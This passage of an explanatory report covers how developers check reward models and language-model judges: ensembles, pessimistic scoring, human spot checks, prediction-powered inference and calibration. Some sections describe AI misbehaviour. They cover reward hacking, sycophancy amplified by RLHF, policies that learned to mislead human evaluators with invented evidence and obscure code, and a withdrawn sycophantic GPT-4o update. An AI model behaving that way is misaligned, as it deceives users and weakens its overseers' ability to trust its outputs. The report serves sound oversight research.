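The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but several heads did better when the training data was UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model made more difference than the method. Models already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons did better than general language models. Starting from a reward model helped most with several heads or a Bayesian last layer, because neither method can change the embedding. Adapters and dropout did better than those two methods when the starting model was a general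 language model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence.

These results may not identify the best method for checking a new policy. If a developer builds all 20 heads on one tuned reward model, every head can have the same *blind spots* as that model, meaning the kinds of input on which it is systematically wrong. *RewardUQ* also did not train policies against any of the reward models, so it did not test whether the bounds widen when a policy begins to exploit the models' errors.

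### Pessimistic scoring

*Pessimistic scoring* lowers a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the ordinary mean with two pessimistic rules. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula:

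pessimistic score = −β · log(average of e^(−r_i/β)),

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The result approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. When the scores are close together relative to β, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

The table applies these rules to two answers that both have a true reward of −1. The ensemble members disagree about the first and agree about the second, which is the padded answer from before.

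| Rule | Scores of 3.0, 0.2 and −0.5 | Scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| Lowest score | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.24 | 2.10 |
| Hahami and colleagues' formula, β = 1 | 0.18 | 2.10 |

Pessimism removes much of the error when one member overrates an answer, but almost none when they all do.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models in a gold-model experiment, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for a single reward model. The two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to it when the labels were noisy.

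With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

Eisenstein and colleagues drew a less favourable conclusion about ensembles from real human comparisons. This may be partly because people share preferences, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every model in the ensemble can learn and training can then exaggerate. Random label errors, like those in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, have no such pattern.

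Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. When they trained the policy on the mean score with clean labels, the variance between ensemble members nearly tripled, which would have been a useful warning. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when they used the mean score, but only about 20% when they penalized variance. If a developer penalizes disagreement during training, low disagreement in the same ensemble afterwards is therefore not reassuring, because training will have favoured responses on which the members agree, including those they all overrate.

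*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards to account for both epistemic uncertainty and uncertainty in people's preferences. This cut incidents of reward exploitation by 93.6% in simple grid worlds, but the method was not tested on language models.

### Measuring unfamiliarity instead of disagreement

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) developed a pessimistic score that needs only one reward model. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network predicts less accurately on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score.

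They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows how often the response selected from 512 candidates was correct.

| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

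On GSM8K, the penalty corrected many of the reward model's mistakes. In one case, the reward model ranked a long answer with an arithmetic error first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On the harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response worked better than using the reward model. The reward model was so unreliable on BigBench-Hard that including its score halved the accuracy.

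This method can flag a response that every member of an ensemble overrates, if the response is unusual. But it measures how familiar a response is, not whether it is correct. Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer with the arithmetic error stood out because it did not follow the required format. The method might therefore penalize a correct answer in a new format much more than a wrong answer in the usual one. The versions of the second network that best predicted the reward model's representations led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

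Disagreement among reward models can rise even as responses become more familiar to them. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) trained three policies with increasingly strong pressure to stay near a reference policy. As this pressure increased, disagreement among three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09, while the responses' average distance from the reward models' training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163. This is weak evidence, because three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and because the paper measured distance before the last stage of training but disagreement during it.

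### Acting on the result

To compare two policies, a developer can have each ensemble member score both policies' responses to the same prompts, then calculate the difference in average score for each member. The scores need no centring because any constant offset in a member's scores cancels out in the subtraction. The spread of these differences shows how much the members disagree about the comparison.

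Suppose three ensemble members estimate the cooking assistant's lead over its starting policy on tax questions at 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3. The average lead is 0.3, but the estimates differ in sign, so they don't establish whether the assistant has improved. The developer should withhold a verdict and ask people to rate the answers. If the estimates are instead 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, the errors specific to each member are probably small, but an error they all share could still account for the whole lead.

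Developers can also flag individual responses when disagreement within the ensemble exceeds a threshold. They might set the threshold so that 5% of familiar responses are flagged. If 30% of a new policy's responses are flagged, the reward model is probably less reliable for that policy. Human ratings can then show whether the reward model overrates or underrates the policy.

People should review the flagged responses rather than discard them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) studies a training method that drops responses on which AI judges disagree, and cautions that this could exclude cases where one judge correctly identifies a safety problem that the others miss.

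People should also rate a random sample of the responses that the ensemble did not flag. The padded answer with scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 would be among the unflagged responses.

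## Human spot checks on the policy's own outputs

People who read the responses can catch errors that an ensemble misses because all its members share them. In a spot check, a developer samples responses from the policy under test, asks people to label them, and compares the labels with the reward model's scores. If the labels match the true reward, the average difference between scores and labels estimates the reward model's average error on that policy's responses. Annotators' mistakes make the estimate less reliable, but the method requires no assumption about how the reward model handles unfamiliar inputs.

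### Drawing and labelling the sample

The responses people check must come from the policy under test, because the reward model's error depends on what it scores. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AI agents doing tasks on websites. Three language-model judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful attempts among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that makes longer attempts could get lower scores from these judges while succeeding just as often. Labels from an agent that makes short attempts would not reveal this.

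The developer should also choose the responses at random. If reviewers read only a new policy's lowest-scoring responses, they could conclude that the reward model is too harsh even if its errors average zero. Some of those responses score low because they are poor and others because the reward model underrates them, so the sample contains a larger share of underrated responses than the policy's output as a whole. Some responses can be more likely to be chosen than others, but every response must have a nonzero chance, and the developer must know what that chance is.

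Labellers should not see the reward model's scores. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers labelling ambiguous material, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a response deserves 0.5 and the reward model gives it 0.8. If a labeller who sees the score moves a third of the way towards it, the label is 0.6 and the measured error is 0.2 instead of 0.3. Mixing the old and new policies' responses and hiding which policy wrote each one also helps.

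Language models that supply labels need the same precaution. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Duricic (2026) had eight models score 20 texts with and without information about earlier attempts, including a previous score. Seven gave lower scores with this information, and warning the models to ignore it did not reduce the overall effect.

### Prediction-powered inference

The simplest way to use the labels is to average them and ignore the reward model. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of labels with a large set of automatic scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the method for judges that pass or fail each response:

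1. The judge scores many of the policy's responses, and the developer averages the scores.
2. People label a separate random sample of the policy's responses, which the judge also scores.
3. The developer subtracts each label from the corresponding score and averages the differences. This is the judge's mean error.
4. The developer subtracts the mean error from the average in step 1.

Suppose a reward model passes 80% of 10,000 responses. On another 200 that people have labelled, it wrongly passes 15% and wrongly fails 3%. Its mean error is 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points, so the estimated share of good responses is 80 − 12 = 68%.

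Chen and colleagues give the variance of this estimate, which can be written as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m.

In this formula, p is the share of responses that the reward model passes, and n and m are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled responses. The share of responses on which the reward model and the labellers disagree is d, and the mean error is b. In the example, p = 0.80, d = 0.18 and b = 0.12, so the variance is 0.000016 + 0.000828. Its square root is 0.029, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

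If the 200 labels alone gave an estimate of 68%, its margin of error would be about 6.5 points. Matching the combined method's precision without the scores would take about 258 labels, or 58 more. Scoring a million more responses would barely narrow the combined method's margin, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how inaccurate the reward model is. The method also works when scores have no fixed zero, because adding a constant to the reward model's scores raises the average in step 1 and the mean error in step 3 by the same amount, so the constant cancels out. In that case, the mean error only corrects the estimate and does not measure how inaccurate the reward model is.

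### Why a poor scorer saves few labels

Suppose the reward model in the example wrongly passes 22% of responses and wrongly fails 10%. Its mean error is still 12 points and the estimate remains 68%, but the margin of error grows to 7.7 points, which is wider than the developer would get from the human checks alone.

A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the scores a weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ · (average score of the unlabelled responses − average score of the labelled ones).

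With λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the labels. For the original reward model, the best weight is about 0.65, which reduces the margin from 5.7 points to 5.3. For the worse reward model, the best weight is about 0.22, and the margin is 6.3 points, barely smaller than with labels alone.

When there are many unlabelled responses, the best weight shrinks the margin by a fraction 1 − √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the scores explain. R² is 0.32 for the original reward model, so the margin shrinks by 18%. Real scorers can explain much less of the variation. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 language-model judge configurations with workers who rated AI-written work from their own occupations. Even after being adjusted to the workers' scale, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation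 in individual ratings, which would shrink the margin by at most about 4.3%.

Lyu and Thompson cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

Scores can be useful even when their overall R² is low. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives a constructed example in which scores rise with quality for half of the cases and fall with it for the other half. The two patterns cancel, so the tuned method gives the scores no weight. Using only the scores from the half where they rise with quality reduces the variance by up to 16%. A developer needs enough labels to find out where the scores are useful.

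### Calibrating on one policy and testing on others

Labelling hundreds of responses from every new policy is expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes learning how scores relate to labels on one policy, then using a smaller labelled sample from each new policy to test whether the relationship still holds.

The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. Two others used the same model, one with a different random seed and the other with different instructions. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth was designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano scored every response. The reference labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment tested how well a cheap judge's scores can predict a more expensive judge's labels.

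The researchers first used a labelled sample of the base policy's responses to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into an expected reference label. The curve can never fall as the score rises. A second version also accounts for response length, because language-model judges often favour long answers whatever their quality.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* then applied the curve to each new policy and calculated a *residual* for every labelled response, which is the reference label minus the label the curve predicts. If a policy's residuals average zero, the curve gives the right average label for that policy. The paper recommends testing this with about 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the test fails, the developer should fit a new curve with labels from that policy or decline to state the policy's level of quality.

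The curve passed the test on the three ordinary policies. On the deliberately unhelpful one, the mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated scores were far too high. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers in a separate test on programming problems, the mean residual was −0.065.

The test can pass even when the mean residual is not zero. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 100 labels has an 80% chance of detecting a mean residual of about 0.056. For the same chance of detection, the mean residual must be about 0.079 with 50 labels or 0.040 with 200. A confidence interval for the mean residual is therefore more informative than a pass. Large errors in opposite directions can also average to zero, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests checking the residuals separately in ten score bands when more detail matters.

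Confidence intervals that ignore the judge's error can be badly wrong. For the four ordinary policies, 95% intervals based on raw scores contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. Intervals that used the curve but treated it as exact contained the true average 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data, and correcting for its mean residual on the labelled responses, raised that rate to about 95%.

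The researchers also tried to judge the four other policies by reweighting the base policy's responses. For three of them, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of responses. Smoothing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the method ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Calibrated scores on fresh responses from each policy ordered 94% correctly.

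Reweighting failed partly because only 19% to 49% of the base policy's responses fell within the range typical of each of the other three policies. The response probabilities used to calculate the weights were also unreliable. The copy with a different random seed should have had an effective sample size close to 100%, but it was 26% before smoothing. The researchers could not separate the effects of these two problems.

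A calibration curve can also fail because the new policy has a different share of good responses. A score of 0.6 may mean a 70% chance of being good for a policy that usually answers well, but a lower chance for one that usually answers badly. In another experiment, people's choices split almost evenly between responses A and B. The estimated share of wins for A was 0.14 too low when the researchers fitted the curve to data in which A won 30% of the time, and 0.14 too high when they fitted it to data in which A won 70% of the time.

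### Reusing error rates from another model

Another kind of correction avoids this problem by measuring the judge's error rates separately for good and bad responses. *Sensitivity* is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad ones that it fails. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, estimates the share of good responses as

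(pass rate + specificity − 1) / J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The denominator is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad responses equally often. In the example with 200 labels, 68% of responses are good and the reward model passes 65 of every 68 good ones, so its sensitivity is 95.6%. It fails 17 of every 32 bad ones, so its specificity is 53.1% and J is 0.49. The formula again gives 68%.

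Developers may be tempted to measure these rates once and reuse them for every policy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this is risky. If two policies share the same error rates, the estimated difference between them is

difference in pass rates / J.

Dividing by J is right if the reward model's error rates are the same across policies, because those errors make real differences look smaller. But it also magnifies differences caused by the reward model. For example, a new policy might also give 68% good responses, but in a format that makes the reward model wrongly fail 13% of its responses instead of 3%. The pass rate would drop from 80% to 70%, and dividing by 0.49 would show a 20-point fall in quality when quality had not changed. If J were 0.1, the same drop would become 100 points.

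Fiedler tested the formula on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B was right 71.8% of the time, a true lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

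| Judge | J on Qwen's answers | J on Gemma's answers | Gemma's lead in pass rate | Gemma's lead after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.38 | 0.09 | −12.7 points | −33.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.18 | −11.5 points | −21.8 points |

Both judges ranked the wrong model higher, and the correction increased the error. The 95% confidence intervals for the corrected leads were entirely below zero, so the wrong result was also statistically significant.

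Measuring the error rates separately for each model did not fix the Rogan-Gladen estimate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels from both models, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of the four intervals lay entirely above the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates, but a small one does not make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen. Correcting both with shared error rates still put Qwen ahead by 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero.

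Ameur and colleagues found similar failures in a partly simulated test with four agents. Using the same set of error rates for all the agents gave biases of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Labelling a random sample of each agent's attempts kept the bias below 0.3 points. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict is not a reliable fix, because it makes the judge wrong even more often on any kind of attempt that it usually gets wrong.

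Measuring error rates for each kind of attempt can work, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labelled attempts from other agents, only 21% of the target agents' attempts were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800, that share rose to 80%, but the average error in estimated success rates was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the target agents' own attempts reduced that error to about 2 points.

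### From prompted judges to trained reward models

Most of these experiments used prompted language models as judges. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares AI-built websites, uses both this kind of judge and a trained reward model. The prompted judge picks the better of two websites. Its choice can depend on which comes first, so the researchers had it judge every pair in both orders. A reward model that scores each response separately can't have this order bias.

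Random sampling and prediction-powered inference work the same way for both kinds of scorer, because they use only scores and labels. Fiedler's formula applies once the developer sets a threshold above which a reward model's score counts as a pass. The measured error rates don't carry over, since they depend on the judge and the task.

Reusing a calibration may be even riskier when the policy has been trained against the reward model. The policies in *Causal Judge Evaluation* and Fiedler's study were existing models that nobody had trained against the judges. Such training is likely to change the reward model's average error on the policy's outputs, and labels collected before training can't measure that change.

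### How many responses to label

The number of labels needed depends on the claim they must support. The table gives the margin of error for a pass rate near 70%, and the highest failure rate that is still plausible if reviewers find no failures. Both figures use 95% confidence and only the human labels.

| Random responses labelled | Margin of error for the pass rate | Upper limit if no failures appear |
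|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 9 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5.2 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 1.6 points | 0.1% |

The last column is calculated from the chance that a check finds no failures. If a share f of responses are failures, the chance that m random responses contain none is (1 − f)^m. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/m. If a check of 300 responses finds no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million responses. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a check of 300 responses would have only a 26% chance of finding a failure.

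Comparing two policies takes more labels than measuring one. If both have pass rates near 70%, estimating the difference to within 5 percentage points takes about 650 labels per policy. Using the same prompts for both reduces this number, because a hard prompt tends to lower both results. If the correlation between the two policies' labels is 0.5, about 325 labels per policy are enough.

These figures are valid only if each response provides separate evidence. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 software tasks, with ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. When they treated the tasks as unrelated, they wrongly found some system better than another in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as a group reduced the error rate to 3.5%.

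Developers should also decide in advance when to stop labelling. If they check the result after every label and stop when it looks decisive, they have many chances to stop on a misleading result. In 200 simulated checks of up to 3,000 responses each, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the checks. Ameur and colleagues' alternative, a *confidence sequence*, allows repeated looks and did so in 99.5% of the checks, but its intervals were wider.

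### Labelling some kinds of response more often

A developer can often learn more from the same number of labels by dividing the responses into groups, called strata, and sampling from each. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with a simple version: sorting the responses into about ten groups by score, randomly sampling the same fraction of each group to label, and averaging the labels.

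Grouping responses by score captures most of the benefit of using the scores. Liu and colleagues tested this on existing sets of human judgments, labelling a quarter of each set. After grouping, the best correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the average squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, because grouping and correction use much of the same information.

Ensemble disagreement can also define the groups. Suppose an ensemble disagrees strongly about 1,000 of a policy's 10,000 responses. The developer labels 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000, and finds that the reward model's average error is 0.30 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. The average over all 200 labelled responses is 0.16, which is far too high because the sample contains too many disputed responses. Weighting each group by its share of the policy's output gives the correct estimate:

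0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048.

The developer can get the same result by weighting each labelled response by one divided by its chance of selection. A disputed response had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts 10 times. Each of the others had a 1 in 90 chance, so it counts 90 times. Ameur and colleagues combine these weights with automatic scores:

estimate = average of [mᵢ + (Rᵢ / qᵢ) · (yᵢ − mᵢ)] over all responses.

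Here mᵢ is the label that the automatic scores predict for response i, yᵢ is its human label, and qᵢ is the chance that it was selected for labelling. Rᵢ is 1 if people labelled the response and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the developer fits each prediction without using that response's own label.

Dividing the labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its errors gives the most precise estimate of the average error. The table shows how precisely 200 labels measure the average error if the standard deviation is 0.4 among disputed responses and 0.1 among the rest.

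| Method | Disputed responses labelled | Others labelled | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, without groups | about 20 | about 180 | 0.025 |
| Same fraction of each group | 20 | 180 | 0.022 |
| Same number from each group | 100 | 100 | 0.019 |
| Best division | 62 | 138 | 0.018 |
| Mostly disputed responses | 180 | 20 | 0.040 |

Spending too many labels on disputed responses is worse than sampling at random, because the few labels left for undisputed responses have to represent 90% of the output. Liu and colleagues saw this problem in real data. The error could increase when labels went mainly to responses the judge was unsure about, because people also disagreed about some responses that the judge scored confidently.

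Developers rarely know the standard deviations in advance, so they may use some labels for a pilot. In Liu and colleagues' tests, using pilot results cautiously improved estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on human preferences. For the question-answering systems, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations with 20,000 attempts, the variance after a pilot was 7.6% above the minimum, barely below the 7.7% for uniform sampling. With 500,000 attempts, it was 1.8% above the minimum.

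Searching disputed responses is more useful than random sampling for finding rare failures. Suppose one response in 1,000 is dangerous, and the ensemble flags 2% of responses as disputed, including 80% of the dangerous ones. About 4% of the flagged responses are then dangerous, so reviewers who label 100 of them should find about four. In 100 random responses, they would probably find none. But this search cannot show that dangerous responses are rare. Even if reviewers check 300 unflagged responses and find no failures, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses could still be dangerous.

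Some evaluators use the results so far to choose what to label next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated a website that mostly asks users to compare the current leading chatbots. A trained reward model stood in for the users, and an average of other models' scores predicted its choices. On each method's worst comparison, 90% intervals from standard tuned prediction-powered inference never contained the true score difference, while intervals using weights based on each comparison's chance of selection contained it 88% of the time.

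Sargent and colleagues also prove that when human preferences are noisy, estimates no longer become more precise at the usual rate if the chance of asking people about a comparison shrinks to zero. Better automatic scores reduce the number of labels needed, but keeping that rate still requires some random human checks.

### Ranking policies and stating their level

Ranking two policies requires less accuracy than stating how good each one is. Suppose 70% of policy A's responses are good and 65% of policy B's are. If a reward model overrates both by 10 points, its estimates are 80% and 75%. Both are too high, but A is still ahead. If it overrates A by 2 points and B by 10, its estimates are 72% and 75%, and the order reverses. In general, the order is wrong when the reward model overrates the worse policy more than the better one, by a margin larger than the true gap in quality.

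*Causal Judge Evaluation* shows that scores can rank policies well while misestimating their levels. The raw scores ordered 91% of policy pairs correctly, but none of the confidence intervals built from them contained the true level. The deliberately unhelpful policy kept its correct rank even though its calibrated score was 0.31 too high.

Lyu and Thompson found the same problem with single responses. Workers judged 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Two judges that ordered pairs almost equally accurately differed by 4.4 points in their average score on a nine-point scale. Only one worker rated each response, so a single disagreement could be the worker's mistake, but random mistakes would not explain such large differences in the averages.

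Calibration removed almost all of the average difference. Using the same constant for every response estimated the overall share of acceptable work about as well, so a correct average is not evidence that a scorer can distinguish good responses from bad ones. Lyu and Thompson recommend testing a judge on the quantity it will be used to report, such as the acceptance rate or the average for an occupation.

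Ranking many policies is difficult even with human judgments. In October 2026, the uncertainty range for the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ran from 1st to 29th place. Sargent and colleagues used automatic scores to narrow such ranges in a simulation. With 10,000 simulated votes, their method correctly identified the best of ten models with 90% confidence in 74% of trials, versus 52% with the votes alone.

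Liu and colleagues found that some methods reduced the error in each system's estimate but picked the best system less often. A ranking depends on the differences between estimates, so a developer choosing between policies should plan the labeling to measure those differences.

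## When the human labels are themselves wrong

A human spot check compares the reward model's scores with people's labels, which can also be wrong. If a label is the true reward plus the annotator's error, then

score − label = reward-model error − annotator error.

Suppose a confident but mistaken tax answer deserves a score of 0.2. The reward model gives it 0.7, and an annotator who doesn't know the tax rule gives it 0.6. The gap between the two scores in the spot check is 0.1, although the reward model's error is 0.5. The gap equals the reward model's error only if the annotator is right, and the average gap over many answers equals the reward model's average error only if the annotators' errors average zero.

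In a comparison of two policies, the annotators' errors cancel only if they are the same on average for both.

### Random mistakes and shared bias

When annotators rate answers on a numerical scale, random errors such as slips of attention tend to cancel, so collecting more labels gives a more accurate average. More labels do not remove a bias that all the annotators share. If every annotator overrates confident answers by 0.1, the average of a thousand ratings is still 0.1 too high.

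Random mistakes are a bigger problem with pass/fail labels. If 90% of responses are good and annotators get a random 10% of labels wrong, they will pass 82%. Labelling more responses makes the estimate more precise, but it will still centre on 82%. Labelling each response several times reduces the error. With three independent labels per response, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the pass rate is about 88%.

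Real annotators' mistakes are correlated. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. If mistakes had been independent, the majority of about five ratings per sentence would have been right about 90% of the time. It was right only 80.6% of the time, evidently because some sentences misled many people.

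If annotators share a bias, a reward model trained on labels like theirs learns it too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If annotators favour agreement, the reward model can learn to overrate it, and training a policy with that reward model then makes agreement more common.

Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores these responses 1 point higher than corrections. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β would agree in 40% of responses when β is 1 and in 65% when β is 0.5. Labellers with the same bias as the reward model would approve of this change. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward differences were common and changed behaviour in every setting they tried.

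### How often annotators agree with experts

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of chatbot responses. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and chose opposite responses on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred a response and the other called a tie.

Agreement can look high by chance. If two annotators each approve 90% of responses at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

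κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement between raters (κ) on emotional support written by language models. Two experts and a group of lay people rated the same sixty responses.

| Quality rated | Between the two experts | Between lay and expert averages |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Reframing the problem | 0.69 | 0.51 |
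| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Lay raters disagreed with the experts about soothing and reframing more than the experts disagreed with each other. The experts often disagreed with each other about endorsing, so a lay rater's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence of a mistake.

Expert agreement also depends on the question. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to rate 200 conversations. The median κ between experts was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Developers should measure agreement among experts before using one expert's labels to judge annotators.

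### An experiment on misled evaluators

Annotators may make more mistakes on a policy's outputs after training than before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied policy regret, tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy against a reward based on human judgments.

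In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one policy against a reward model built for this task and another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program and earned a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

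Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Reference answers and a fuller set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, showed which outputs were correct.

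| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased the share of correct outputs. To compare fairly how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained policy's outputs, depending on the setting. In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not put in less effort.

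The trained question-answering policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed all of an evaluator's tests despite being wrong. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have concluded that training had improved the policies.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), a later re-examination by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, casts doubt on how ordinary the training was. It reports that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so they could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third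 of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack time to check everything.

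Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. The original experiment is still good evidence that the same evaluators can be much less accurate on one policy's outputs than on another's, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training causes this, since the policies often had no way to learn the correct answer.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A case from a widely used product shows how several kinds of human judgment can conflict. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before release:

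- Automatic evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it.
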